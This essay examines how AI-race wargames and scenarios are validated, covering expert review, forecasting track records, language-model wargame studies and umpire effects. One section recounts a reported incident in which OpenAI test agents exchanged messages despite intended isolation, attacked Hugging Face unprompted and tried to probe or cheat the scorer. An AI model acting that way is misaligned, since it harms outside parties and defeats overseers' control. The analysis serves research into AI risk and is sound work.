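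A slower pace could also change the politics. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted rate, events that the scenario places three years after the start of 2025 would happen after about 55 months (36 / 0.65), in the summer of 2029. A new US president will have taken office by then, perhaps with a different policy towards China. The calculation is crude, because AI accelerates its own development in the scenario and the ratio might not stay constant. But changing the scenario's dates would still mean reconsidering the decisions in it.

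### The projects compared

In the table, "none described" refers to the published accounts discussed above. It doesn't mean that no check took place.

| Game or scenario | Type of expert and role | Part checked | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | AI researchers as designers and facilitators; people working or training in AI among the players | Pace of AI progress, by the designers afterwards; choice of actors, in early trials | Reflections of three facilitators on 43 games, with forms for 17; no outside review of the scenario described |
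| Robot Insurgency | Players chosen for career and knowledge; a subject-matter expert as briefer; two RAND colleagues as referees | The report | Account of four runs; no outside review of the scenario described |
| Two Moonshots | Policymakers among the players; RAND's peer reviewers as referees | The report | Account of six runs; no outside review of the scenario described |
| Societal Warfare | Former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers as players; RAND's peer reviewers as referees | The report | Findings from seven games with standard notes; no outside review of the scenario described |
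| Tsunami | None described | None described | Lessons from designing and playing the game |
| Breakwater | None described | None described | Initial observations and hypotheses from early plays |
| *AI 2027* | More than 100 people who gave feedback, including dozens each in AI governance and technical AI work | Unclear for the feedback; pace of AI progress in 2025, by the authors | Totals for feedback and exercises; the authors' own grading |

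## What can experts say about a situation that has never occurred?

An officer who estimates how long a brigade needs to cross a river has usually seen brigades do it, and has seen some estimates turn out wrong. People gain this kind of expertise by acting in many cases, learning the results and correcting their judgement. No state has yet faced a rival that was about to gain AGI, so reviewers of the Aldia–Berun game have to judge a kind of crisis that nobody has been able to learn from.

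### What carries over and what doesn't

Much of the game would be familiar to specialists. Berun's leaders would send orders down the same chain of command as today, Aldia's allies would still worry about the risks of promising support, and a warship would take as long as it does now to reach the chip supplier's ports. Players can also learn facts about such things from a game. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally, instead of expecting it to arrive automatically. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, treats this as unconditional knowledge, unlike most of what players learn from a game. Officials who play Aldia might similarly discover that no ministry has the legal power to shut down a company's data centre, which would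 be worth knowing even if AGI were never developed.

This knowledge may not hold for the whole scenario. If Berun's generals start taking advice from AI systems, orders may move faster or skip the staff officers who now slow them down. A military reviewer's judgement is therefore most reliable for the opening weeks, before the technology has changed how either government works.

Other questions have no past cases to draw on. Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley that sorts problems by what people don't know about them. Engineering problems, whose elements people fully understand, are at one end. Further along, analysts may know only the odds that a submarine is in a certain area or that an attack will succeed, or they may face an opponent who chooses freely. The far end is what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people understand important elements too poorly to state the problem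 in any of these ways.

The Aldia–Berun game contains several of these kinds of problems. A cyber officer can compare the one-in-three chance of theft with past operations, and diplomats have experience of opponents who must choose between stealing and bargaining. But the questions of how quickly an AI system could design its successor, and what that successor could do, are at the far end of Hanley's scale. The designers still need a number for the rules, so they write that stolen weights are worth six months, and on paper this figure looks as solid as the odds of theft.

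A specialist on Berun can only partly predict from experience how its leaders would read the news. The specialist may know whom the president trusts and how he reacted to earlier threats, but none of those threats was a rival close to AGI, so he or she has to choose an analogy. One specialist might reason from the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union faced an American monopoly on atomic weapons and hurried to build its own. Another might compare AGI to computers or jet engines, where states have often tolerated a rival's lead for years. Knowing Berun well doesn't show which analogy fits, because that depends on what AGI could do.

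A question can easily involve both subjects an expert knows and subjects they don't. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a project in which the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign-policy experts to predict how frontier AI capabilities, and the structures that might govern them, would affect the global order. Experts on alliances can say a good deal about the global order, but their answers also depend on what AI systems will be able to do, which is outside their field.

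A careful reviewer can answer conditionally. A Berun specialist might write that if the leaders believed Aldia was a year from AGI, they would meet within a day and hear from the intelligence services first. The specialist would then be endorsing the scenario's description of the meeting, but not the leaders' belief or the one-year timeline. If the published report says only that "a specialist on Berun reviewed the scenario", readers will probably assume the specialist approved all of it. Designers who asked the wrong specialist can find a better one, but nobody has seen what happens after AGI, so an honest reviewer would label any assumption about it a conjecture.

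### Plausible and probable

A reviewer can find every step of a story likely even though the whole story is unlikely. Take five steps from the Aldia–Berun game:

1. Aldia's newest system can do much of the work of designing its successor.
2. Berun's leaders believe that it can.
3. They order a theft instead of offering a deal.
4. Their spies obtain the weights within a year.
5. Berun's engineers get the stolen system running on the chips they have.

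Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The story is about twice as likely to fail somewhere as to happen in full. Each figure already takes the earlier steps into account, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Small differences in confidence change the result considerably. The story's probability rises to 59 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance and falls to 17 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance. The steps would need an average chance of about 87 per cent for the story to be more likely than not.

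The word "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. A step with a 2 per cent chance is plausible as long as nothing rules it out. If four steps each have an 80 per cent chance and a fifth has a 2 per cent chance, the chance of the whole scenario is below 1 per cent, yet a reviewer could truthfully call every step plausible.

A low probability isn't by itself a reason to reject a scenario, since any detailed alternative would be unlikely too. A scenario with a 33 per cent chance could even be the most likely one. Berun might also catch up by hiring Aldian engineers or making its own breakthrough, so its overall chance of catching up is higher than its chance of doing so by this route.

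Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

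Scenario writers routinely supply reasons for events because players need them. A briefing that explains which Berun minister argued for the theft, and what intelligence persuaded him, is easier to believe than a bare statement that Berun steals the weights. To see whether the detail has swayed the reviewers, designers could ask half of them how likely Berun is to steal the weights within a year, and the other half how likely the full story is. If the second group's estimate is higher, the designers should not treat either group's sense of realism as a guide to likelihood.

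### How AI specialists have done as forecasters

AI specialists have real knowledge of present systems and get quick feedback on it, since a new model either passes a test or fails. But forecasting is a different skill, so this knowledge may not enable them to supply the missing probabilities. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) discusses Philip Tetlock's study of experts' political forecasts, in which specialists and generalists alike became less accurate as the events became more distant. Contrary to a common claim, the study did not find that experts were no better than chance. It also presented no direct evidence on whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile.

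There is now some evidence about AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned AI performance on tests, and forecasters had given the actual results these chances:

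| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One result that the experts gave a 25 per cent chance proves little about their judgement, because such results should occur a quarter of the time. If the four results were independent, the experts' figures would give about a 0.2 per cent chance of all four. But they are not independent, because general progress in AI raised all the scores, so the four surprises are closer to one large misjudgement of the pace of progress.

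Experts sometimes overestimate technological progress too, so designers can't correct for this by assuming that they always underestimate it. In the same tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across the resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not demonstrably beat the trend either. A trend line is therefore a sensible check on the nine-month lead in the Aldia–Berun game, at least for its first few turns.

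The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, the set had only 15 problems, and according to a note beneath the post, earlier models had between them already solved three, so only two of the five GPT-5.2 solved were new.

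A similar thing happened in spring 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes 80 per cent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of this measure. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks.

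Forecasts of AGI are much less precise. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, so the middle half of the forecast covers 26 years. A game that puts AGI in 2029 falls in the early tail of this forecast, but the panel's record on nearer questions is a reason not to dismiss the date.

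The definition matters as much as the date. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Smith and colleagues note that other definitions focus on how quickly a system could improve beyond human ability. Aldia's newest system, which can do much of the work of designing its successor, might exist long before one that meets the institute's definition. An AI specialist who rejects the scenario's date may only be using a stricter definition than the designers did.

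Experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the variation in experts' forecasts came about equally from differences between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. On the programming problems, for example, a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030, almost twice the median expert's figure.

Experts can agree on a number but disagree about its causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue. In the Aldia–Berun game, two reviewers might both accept the nine-month lead, one because Aldia has more chips and the other because it has better researchers. They would then give opposite answers about whether the lead would last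 if the chip supplier changed sides.

Such numbers are also easy to misread. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the panel's figures for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress came from a question about what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario. A panellist who expects 30 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid" does not necessarily think rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance. A designer who presented these figures as probabilities in a briefing could mislead players, even though the expert data are genuine.

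Designers also cannot settle the long-term questions by picking the forecasters with the best recent record. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

### An imagined attack and a real one

One premise from a game about AGI now has a partial precedent. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which appeared in October 2025, players face a massive cyberattack that turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

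OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models at the time, under weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained access to parts of OpenAI's research network, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

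The two accounts emphasize different motives, even though the agents' recorded reasoning was available to read. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed more than a thousand very long transcripts, mostly with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked records of a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

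The attack does confirm part of the exercise's premise. In 2025, a reviewer could reasonably have objected that AI agents would not break into an outside organisation on their own initiative, or cooperate in large numbers to do it. The attack has since refuted that objection. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes how the incident defied her expectations, so a reviewer who had doubted the premise would not have been the only expert surprised.

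The problem of attribution also turned out to be real, though in a milder form. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Players in the exercise, by contrast, don't know at first that AI agents are involved. OpenAI traced the attack by investigating activity on its own systems. If agents had escaped to computers that no cooperative company controlled, finding the source could have taken far longer.

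The rest of the exercise still has no precedent. In it, agents with unknown motives spread through the world's digital infrastructure and undermine economies and armed forces. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could stop the evaluation runs. The incident did not require AGI or arise from a race between states, and it provides no evidence about how a president's advisers would respond to a worldwide attack.

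The conditions were unusual, too. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Agents that faced impossible problems, with weakened safeguards and a lot of computing power, may not behave like agents in ordinary use. The attack shows that such behaviour is possible, but we can't estimate how common it would be from a single incident in a hacking test.

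RAND deserves only limited credit for foresight. Its designers called their crises plausible but made no claim about how likely they were, and with nine scenarios, they had nine chances to match a later event. Forecasting questions are stricter because they define in advance what will count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the models had already been released.

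That survey also covered AI-driven events that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and panellists most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes harm close to that scale at Hugging Face. The July attack therefore makes one route to a major disaster more plausible, but the forecast remains unresolved.

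### Is a plausible premise enough?

Designers of exploratory games have a good reason not to wait for reliable probabilities. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are so uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through laws and policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so officials need practice responding to crises that nobody can predict in detail. Girven similarly describes the exercises as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. But that feedback comes from other people in the room, and it can't correct the players' beliefs about AI the way a brigade's late arrival corrects an officer's estimate.

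Rubel gives the exploratory side some support by arguing that a wargame can never be truly predictive and at best indicates possibilities and some potential links between cause and effect. Players and observers see relationships that would otherwise be hard to notice, which prepares them to make decisions in a complicated situation. The scenario planners' test of plausibility likewise requires only that a scenario could happen.

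However, one of Rubel's warnings suggests that plausibility isn't sufficient. Suppose a software fault shows an enemy unit in the wrong place and a team acts on it. Deception happens in real wars, but Rubel says the umpire shouldn't explain the mistake as enemy deception unless the designers had deliberately built such deception into the game, because the team's decisions now follow from a defect. The same would apply if a typing error gave Berun twice as many chips as the designers intended. Smugglers could plausibly have supplied the extra chips, but the game still wouldn't be a sound study of how Berun behaves when chips are scarce.

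Another objection is that officials and journalists may take a detailed story with dates and named leaders as a forecast, even if its designers know it is only one possibility. This fear is reasonable, since even professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment judged the more detailed event more likely. A date in the title, as in *AI 2027*, probably strengthens the impression. Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage", and notes that people who have invested heavily in a game have little incentive to criticise it. Neither the experiment nor Rubel's essay measures how often officials confuse scenarios with forecasts.

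The critics have the stronger case once someone has to spend money. Suppose Aldia's government has played nine plausible crises and can afford to prepare for two. It can't use plausibility to choose, because all nine are plausible. If it picks the two it found most memorable, it has judged likelihood without noticing. This problem is worst for expensive measures that are useful only if one particular scenario occurs.

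Designers could lower the risk of confusion by publishing, beside the scenario, rough estimates of how likely its main premise is. They might report, for example, that four AI specialists, working separately, put the chance of a successful theft within three years at between 2 and 40 per cent. Such a wide range would be a weak forecast, but the minister would see that the specialists who found the story plausible disagreed about how likely it was.

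## Does a realistic scenario make the game's outcome believable?

Specialists who approve the Aldia–Berun scenario have approved only the situation at the start of the first turn. What happens afterwards also depends on who plays, what they want, which moves they may make and how the umpire decides the results. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) divide a professional military wargame into ten elements, of which the scenario is only one, and list ways each can make a game fail. They drew on their experience designing games at the Center for Naval Analyses and the US Naval War College, and don't claim the result is scientific. More recently, researchers have used language models to test how results change with the players and the rules. Their tests simulated military crises rather than an AI race, but a game like Aldia–Berun has the same elements.

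### The same scenario with different players

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same scenario to people and language models. It is set in 2026, when a US carrier strike group confronts many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 human players had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and formed 48 teams. Each team played National Security Council members advising the US president.

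In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned from a briefing that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The teams' choices in the first move did not affect this briefing. The researchers randomly varied three details: the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China then tried to escalate or to keep the status quo.

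Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, received the same material. In each game, one model wrote an imaginary six-person team's discussion and then the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each configuration. All three models are now obsolete, so their specific choices are mainly of historical interest.

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was also more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese vessels. Counting matching actions can overstate how well a model substitutes for experts, because it gives opening fire the same weight as gathering intelligence, even though opening fire is far more likely to start a war.

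The models were more restrained than the people in some choices and more aggressive in others. In the first move, all three models were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. In the second move, all three were more likely to expand defence production at home. After a restrained first move, human teams acted aggressively in the second about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models. The human figure is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points.

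The simulated discussions differed more obviously. The imaginary advisers made short statements and almost never disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the decisions. A reviewer could therefore approve the role descriptions for such a game even though they had no detectable effect on play.

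The length of the simulated discussion did change what the simulated Americans did in the Taiwan scenario, although this setting has nothing to do with Taiwan and no reviewer of the scenario would see it. When the researchers asked for a longer discussion before the decision, the models chose more actions overall and more aggressive ones.

China's posture affected the decisions of the people and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy affected none of them. This suggests that conclusions about which details matter may hold across different players better than those about what players will do. The experts' choices can't be assumed correct either, because the sample leaned towards the American perspective and nobody knows what a real National Security Council would have decided.

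### What the rules reward

A reasonable goal can push play in a direction that its author did not intend. The briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Few reviewers would object to that list, but in Lamparth and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often with the list than without it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose certain orders to hold fire.

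Scoring rules can have a larger effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in total. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centres.

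Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent). The true figure may be slightly lower because he counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards. Two of the higher options are threats of a strategic attack, which a state could make without having used a nuclear weapon.

Payne's rules help explain why the figure is so high. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numerical value of each option, but they saw the results of earlier turns. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, another rule limited the territory that a state could win by threatening a strategic attack. A state that relied on such threats therefore had a reason to use a nuclear weapon.

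No model ever chose one of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. It is less puzzling given that a side loses territory under the rules if it concedes and its opponent does not. Payne also treats the tournament as support for the strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. That conclusion is partly circular, because the rules give territory to the side that escalates further.

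A reviewer could find some of the pressure by reading the briefings. In one scenario, each side learned that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". But another scenario's briefing described allies who would reconsider their commitments if the state backed down. A specialist in alliances could reasonably call that realistic without knowing how the game awarded territory.

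The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain the outcomes. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold only 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. The only game that stayed below the threshold was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold every time. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, in some of which the state also faced destruction.

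A rule about accidents also added chance to the results. After a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Three choices in the tournament ended up as all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were lesser choices by GPT-5.2 that accidents escalated. Accidents could only make an action more extreme, never cause a launch to fail, so a count of these attacks partly reflects the designer's assumptions about accidents.

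People also adapt to a game's rules. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computerised training game, with his radars off. He had noticed that the computer changed from two-minute to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way, so he waited for the change before switching the radars on and firing back. An analyst who did not know this might have mistaken it for tactical skill.

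### Objectives or training data?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the kind of escalation Payne had reported. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version of the game, the players set their own aims. The states demonstrated nuclear weapons but found ways out of the crisis and avoided war. In the second version, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided war without any nuclear demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

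League and Dawson suggest that escalation in AI wargames comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. In an earlier War on the Rocks essay, which they quote, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue instead that the text used to train language models is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. If Panda and Reddie are right, rewriting Red's objective addresses only part of the problem.

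League and Dawson acknowledge that they can conclude little. They ran each version "just a few" times and do not give the exact number. If they ran each of the first two versions three times, for example, and both had the same underlying rate of nuclear attack, that rate could be as high as 39 per cent and still be compatible with six games without an attack, by the usual one-in-twenty standard. The third version gives good reason to suspect that the objective affects the outcome, but a few runs cannot show how strongly.

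League and Dawson's comparison with Payne is harder to interpret because their game differed from his in at least two ways. Their players began without specified goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which change mattered.

Both explanations can be partly right. Training may determine what a model does once someone has told it to win. The peaceful games count against a strong version of Panda and Reddie's argument, in which models escalate whatever their objective. But Payne's models behaved very differently from one another under the same rules, so objectives alone don't explain the behavior. The overly restrained Russia in NSI's Arctic game also fits both explanations.

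Researchers could separate these influences by writing four versions of one crisis, varying whether players are given an explicit objective and whether they choose moves from a menu or write their own. Running each version 50 times with each of three models would take 600 games, which is practical with language models. If the objective mattered most, nuclear use would be higher in both versions that included it. If training mattered most, nuclear use would differ more between models than between versions.

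In a game about an AI race, the wording of the objective could matter just as much. A Berun team told "do not let Aldia reach AGI first" has little reason to negotiate, while one told "keep Berun secure" could decide that a treaty serves it better than theft. A China or Russia specialist might find both instructions realistic, since governments say both kinds of thing, but the instructions could lead to opposite results.

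### How an umpire's beliefs enter the result

Even with the same players and objectives, different umpires can produce different outcomes. Epstein summarises an argument by Downes-Martin, who chaired the 2017 working group, that umpires are dominant players, not the impartial controllers designers take them for, because whoever decides what each move achieves controls the world everyone else has to respond to. Downes-Martin recommends analysing umpires' behaviour the same way as players'.

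If an umpire, rather than a fixed rule, sets the odds of theft in the Aldia–Berun game, Berun's chance of getting the weights can vary even when the scenario and the players' orders are identical. One umpire might trust Aldia's security and give each attempt a one-in-six chance. Another might think that determined spies usually get in and give each attempt a one-in-two chance. If Berun tries once in each of the year's four turns, it gets the weights 52 per cent of the time with the first umpire and 94 per cent with the second.

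The umpire's belief can also change what the players do next. If the first two thefts fail, Berun's team may give up and offer a treaty. Analysts might then report that states turn to diplomacy when they fall behind, although the players were responding to one umpire's confidence in Aldian security.

Fixed rules are also based on beliefs, which can be harder to notice. In an appendix to Weuve and colleagues' paper, Rubel recalls a large game for military students in which a computer simulation decided the results of battles. The students who commanded the air forces kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave their tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Somebody had written that part of the program before aircraft had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles.

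Even a perfect review of that game's scenario would not have fixed the error. The students noticed it because they knew what their aircraft could do. Players in the Aldia–Berun game have no comparable experience of AGI, so an outdated assumption about how many chips a stolen system needs could affect every game without anyone noticing.

Umpires who judge freely may also allow things without working out the details, which Rubel calls a "hand wave". His example is a Marine brigade that joins up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. He accepts hand waves in games about future capabilities, provided the umpires keep track of their assumptions. A game about AGI could hardly avoid them. An umpire's decision to let Berun's engineers start the stolen system within days may be defensible, but readers need to know that the umpire made it.

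Time pressure gives umpires still more influence. Officials can spare only a few days, so a game director may jump ahead several weeks to reach the phase the sponsor wants to study. The umpires must then assume what the players would have decided in between. Rubel writes that such a game becomes partly a story the umpires tell. He also warns about umpires who report the players' losses without explaining them. Real commanders lack information too, but these players lack it because the umpire hurried, so their next decision is weak evidence of what a commander would do.

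Changing the umpire can reverse many results without changing the totals much. Epstein's test used an exercise based on the Hugging Face attack, with scripted actions and fixed dice rolls. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The exercise's rules set a target of 9 and added a bonus of 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI judge that was free to set its own target chose 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed on the same roll.

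A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 results that the rules had produced. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. These totals understate how much the choice of judge matters, because it also changed which actions succeeded, and in an AI race a successful theft of model weights matters much more than a routine press statement.

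A few rulings can also determine a main conclusion. One of the exercise's four published findings depended on 15 rulings, and most of the AI judges changed how often it appeared. The original rules also favoured the players. On average, players claimed a 58.5 per cent chance of success, but the rules gave them 74.3 per cent, partly because they added a bonus when players listed more arguments for an action than against it.

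Epstein measured how much the rulings varied but did not assess which ones were right. His players followed a script, so they could not react to a changed result. In a live game, reversing an early ruling could lead players to make different choices. The effect on the final outcome might then be larger than his figures suggest, or later events might cancel it out.

### What a reviewer would have to examine

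The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the claim. Checking the record is enough to verify a report's claim that Berun's players stole the weights in four games out of five. If the report also claims that a state in Berun's position would probably steal them, the reviewer has to consider whether the players, objectives, rules or umpires produced the thefts.

The reviewer would first check the players' real jobs and their roles in the game. Weuve and colleagues warn that people who play far above their own rank tend to focus on problems they know, so a junior officer playing a president may concentrate on moving ships. If a language model is playing, the reviewer needs its exact version, the full prompt and settings such as the length of any simulated discussion.

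Players respond to what the game rewards as well as to its written objectives. Weuve and colleagues recommend checking for unstated victory conditions and asking how the designers know that players understood them. A practical test is to work out before play which strategy would score best under the rules. If Berun's best score always comes from theft, competent players will steal, regardless of any peaceful aims in the briefing.

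A reviewer also needs the full list of permitted moves and a record of moves that players proposed but could not make, such as inviting inspectors when the rules did not cover inspections.

The most useful document for adjudication is a log of each ruling, the reason for it and the assumptions behind it. A second umpire with different views could then judge the same moves with the same dice rolls, as Epstein's AI judges did. Epstein recommends publishing the number of rulings behind each conclusion, so readers can see whether a finding about state behaviour depends on two lucky rolls.

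Analysts need to record players' reasons as carefully as their moves. Downes-Martin observes in Weuve and colleagues' paper that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone writes it down immediately. The figure is a rule of thumb, but games do lose this data. A Berun team may have stolen the weights because it feared Aldia, because it distrusted any treaty or because the afternoon was nearly over. An analyst can learn something about states only from the first two reasons.

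Language models leave a much fuller written record. The models in Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but that reasoning did not always match their decisions. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its position was getting worse, then continued the restraint that was making it lose. A reviewer should therefore compare a model's stated reasons with its moves over many turns instead of accepting a convincing paragraph.

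Much of this work calls for a game designer or an operations researcher, who may know nothing about Berun. A regional specialist can still help by saying which results would be surprising. If the specialist thinks Berun might well accept a treaty, the designer can play through the rules to see whether a competent team could ever reach one.

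## Which other checks can support expert review?

A specialist who reads the scenario or watches one session will usually miss faults that appear only when someone reruns the game, changes a rule or compares the results with other evidence. Designers can look for these faults in several ways, but most take more work than a review, and all are harder to use for a race to AGI than for a battle.

### Replaying a historical case

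In a replay, designers set up a past conflict under the game's rules and compare the results with what really happened. Rohrer's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* recommends this for classroom games about battles. Because the dice make each game end differently, students play the same battle many times and record how often each side wins and how many casualties it suffers. They compare these figures with the real battle. If the game is small, students who play alone can collect several results quickly.

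A replay tests the whole game model at once. Rohrer points out that a match gives the model some overall validity but doesn't confirm each simplifying assumption, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the designers of the Aldia–Berun game test their theft rules on the early nuclear race. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The rules might reproduce the four-year gap because they overestimate how much the stolen designs helped and underestimate the Soviet engineers. These errors may not cancel out in a game about AI, because a thief can run stolen model weights but still has to build a bomb from a stolen design.

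One historical case also provides little evidence. If one set of rules produces the four-year gap in 60 per cent of games and another produces it in 30 per cent, the real outcome favours the first set by only two to one. It would take five independent, equally strong cases in favour of the first set to reach 32 to one (2⁵). There have been few races for a decisive technology, and they differ in important ways.

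Designers who know how a case ended may adjust the rules until the game reproduces it, so they should test the final rules on a second case. Players may also recognise the case. Language models are especially likely to, because their training text includes a lot of history, and they may recall the ending instead of reasoning towards it. For a game about AI, replaying past cases works best for testing the parts that have historical precedents, such as how long a government takes to respond to news of a rival's weapons programme.

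### Repeating the game with one assumption changed

Sensitivity analysis doesn't require a real outcome for comparison, and the 2017 working group recommended it for questionable assumptions. Rohrer suggests recording each battle plan's results in a table, with a column for each version of the rules. The table then shows whether a plan wins under only one version.

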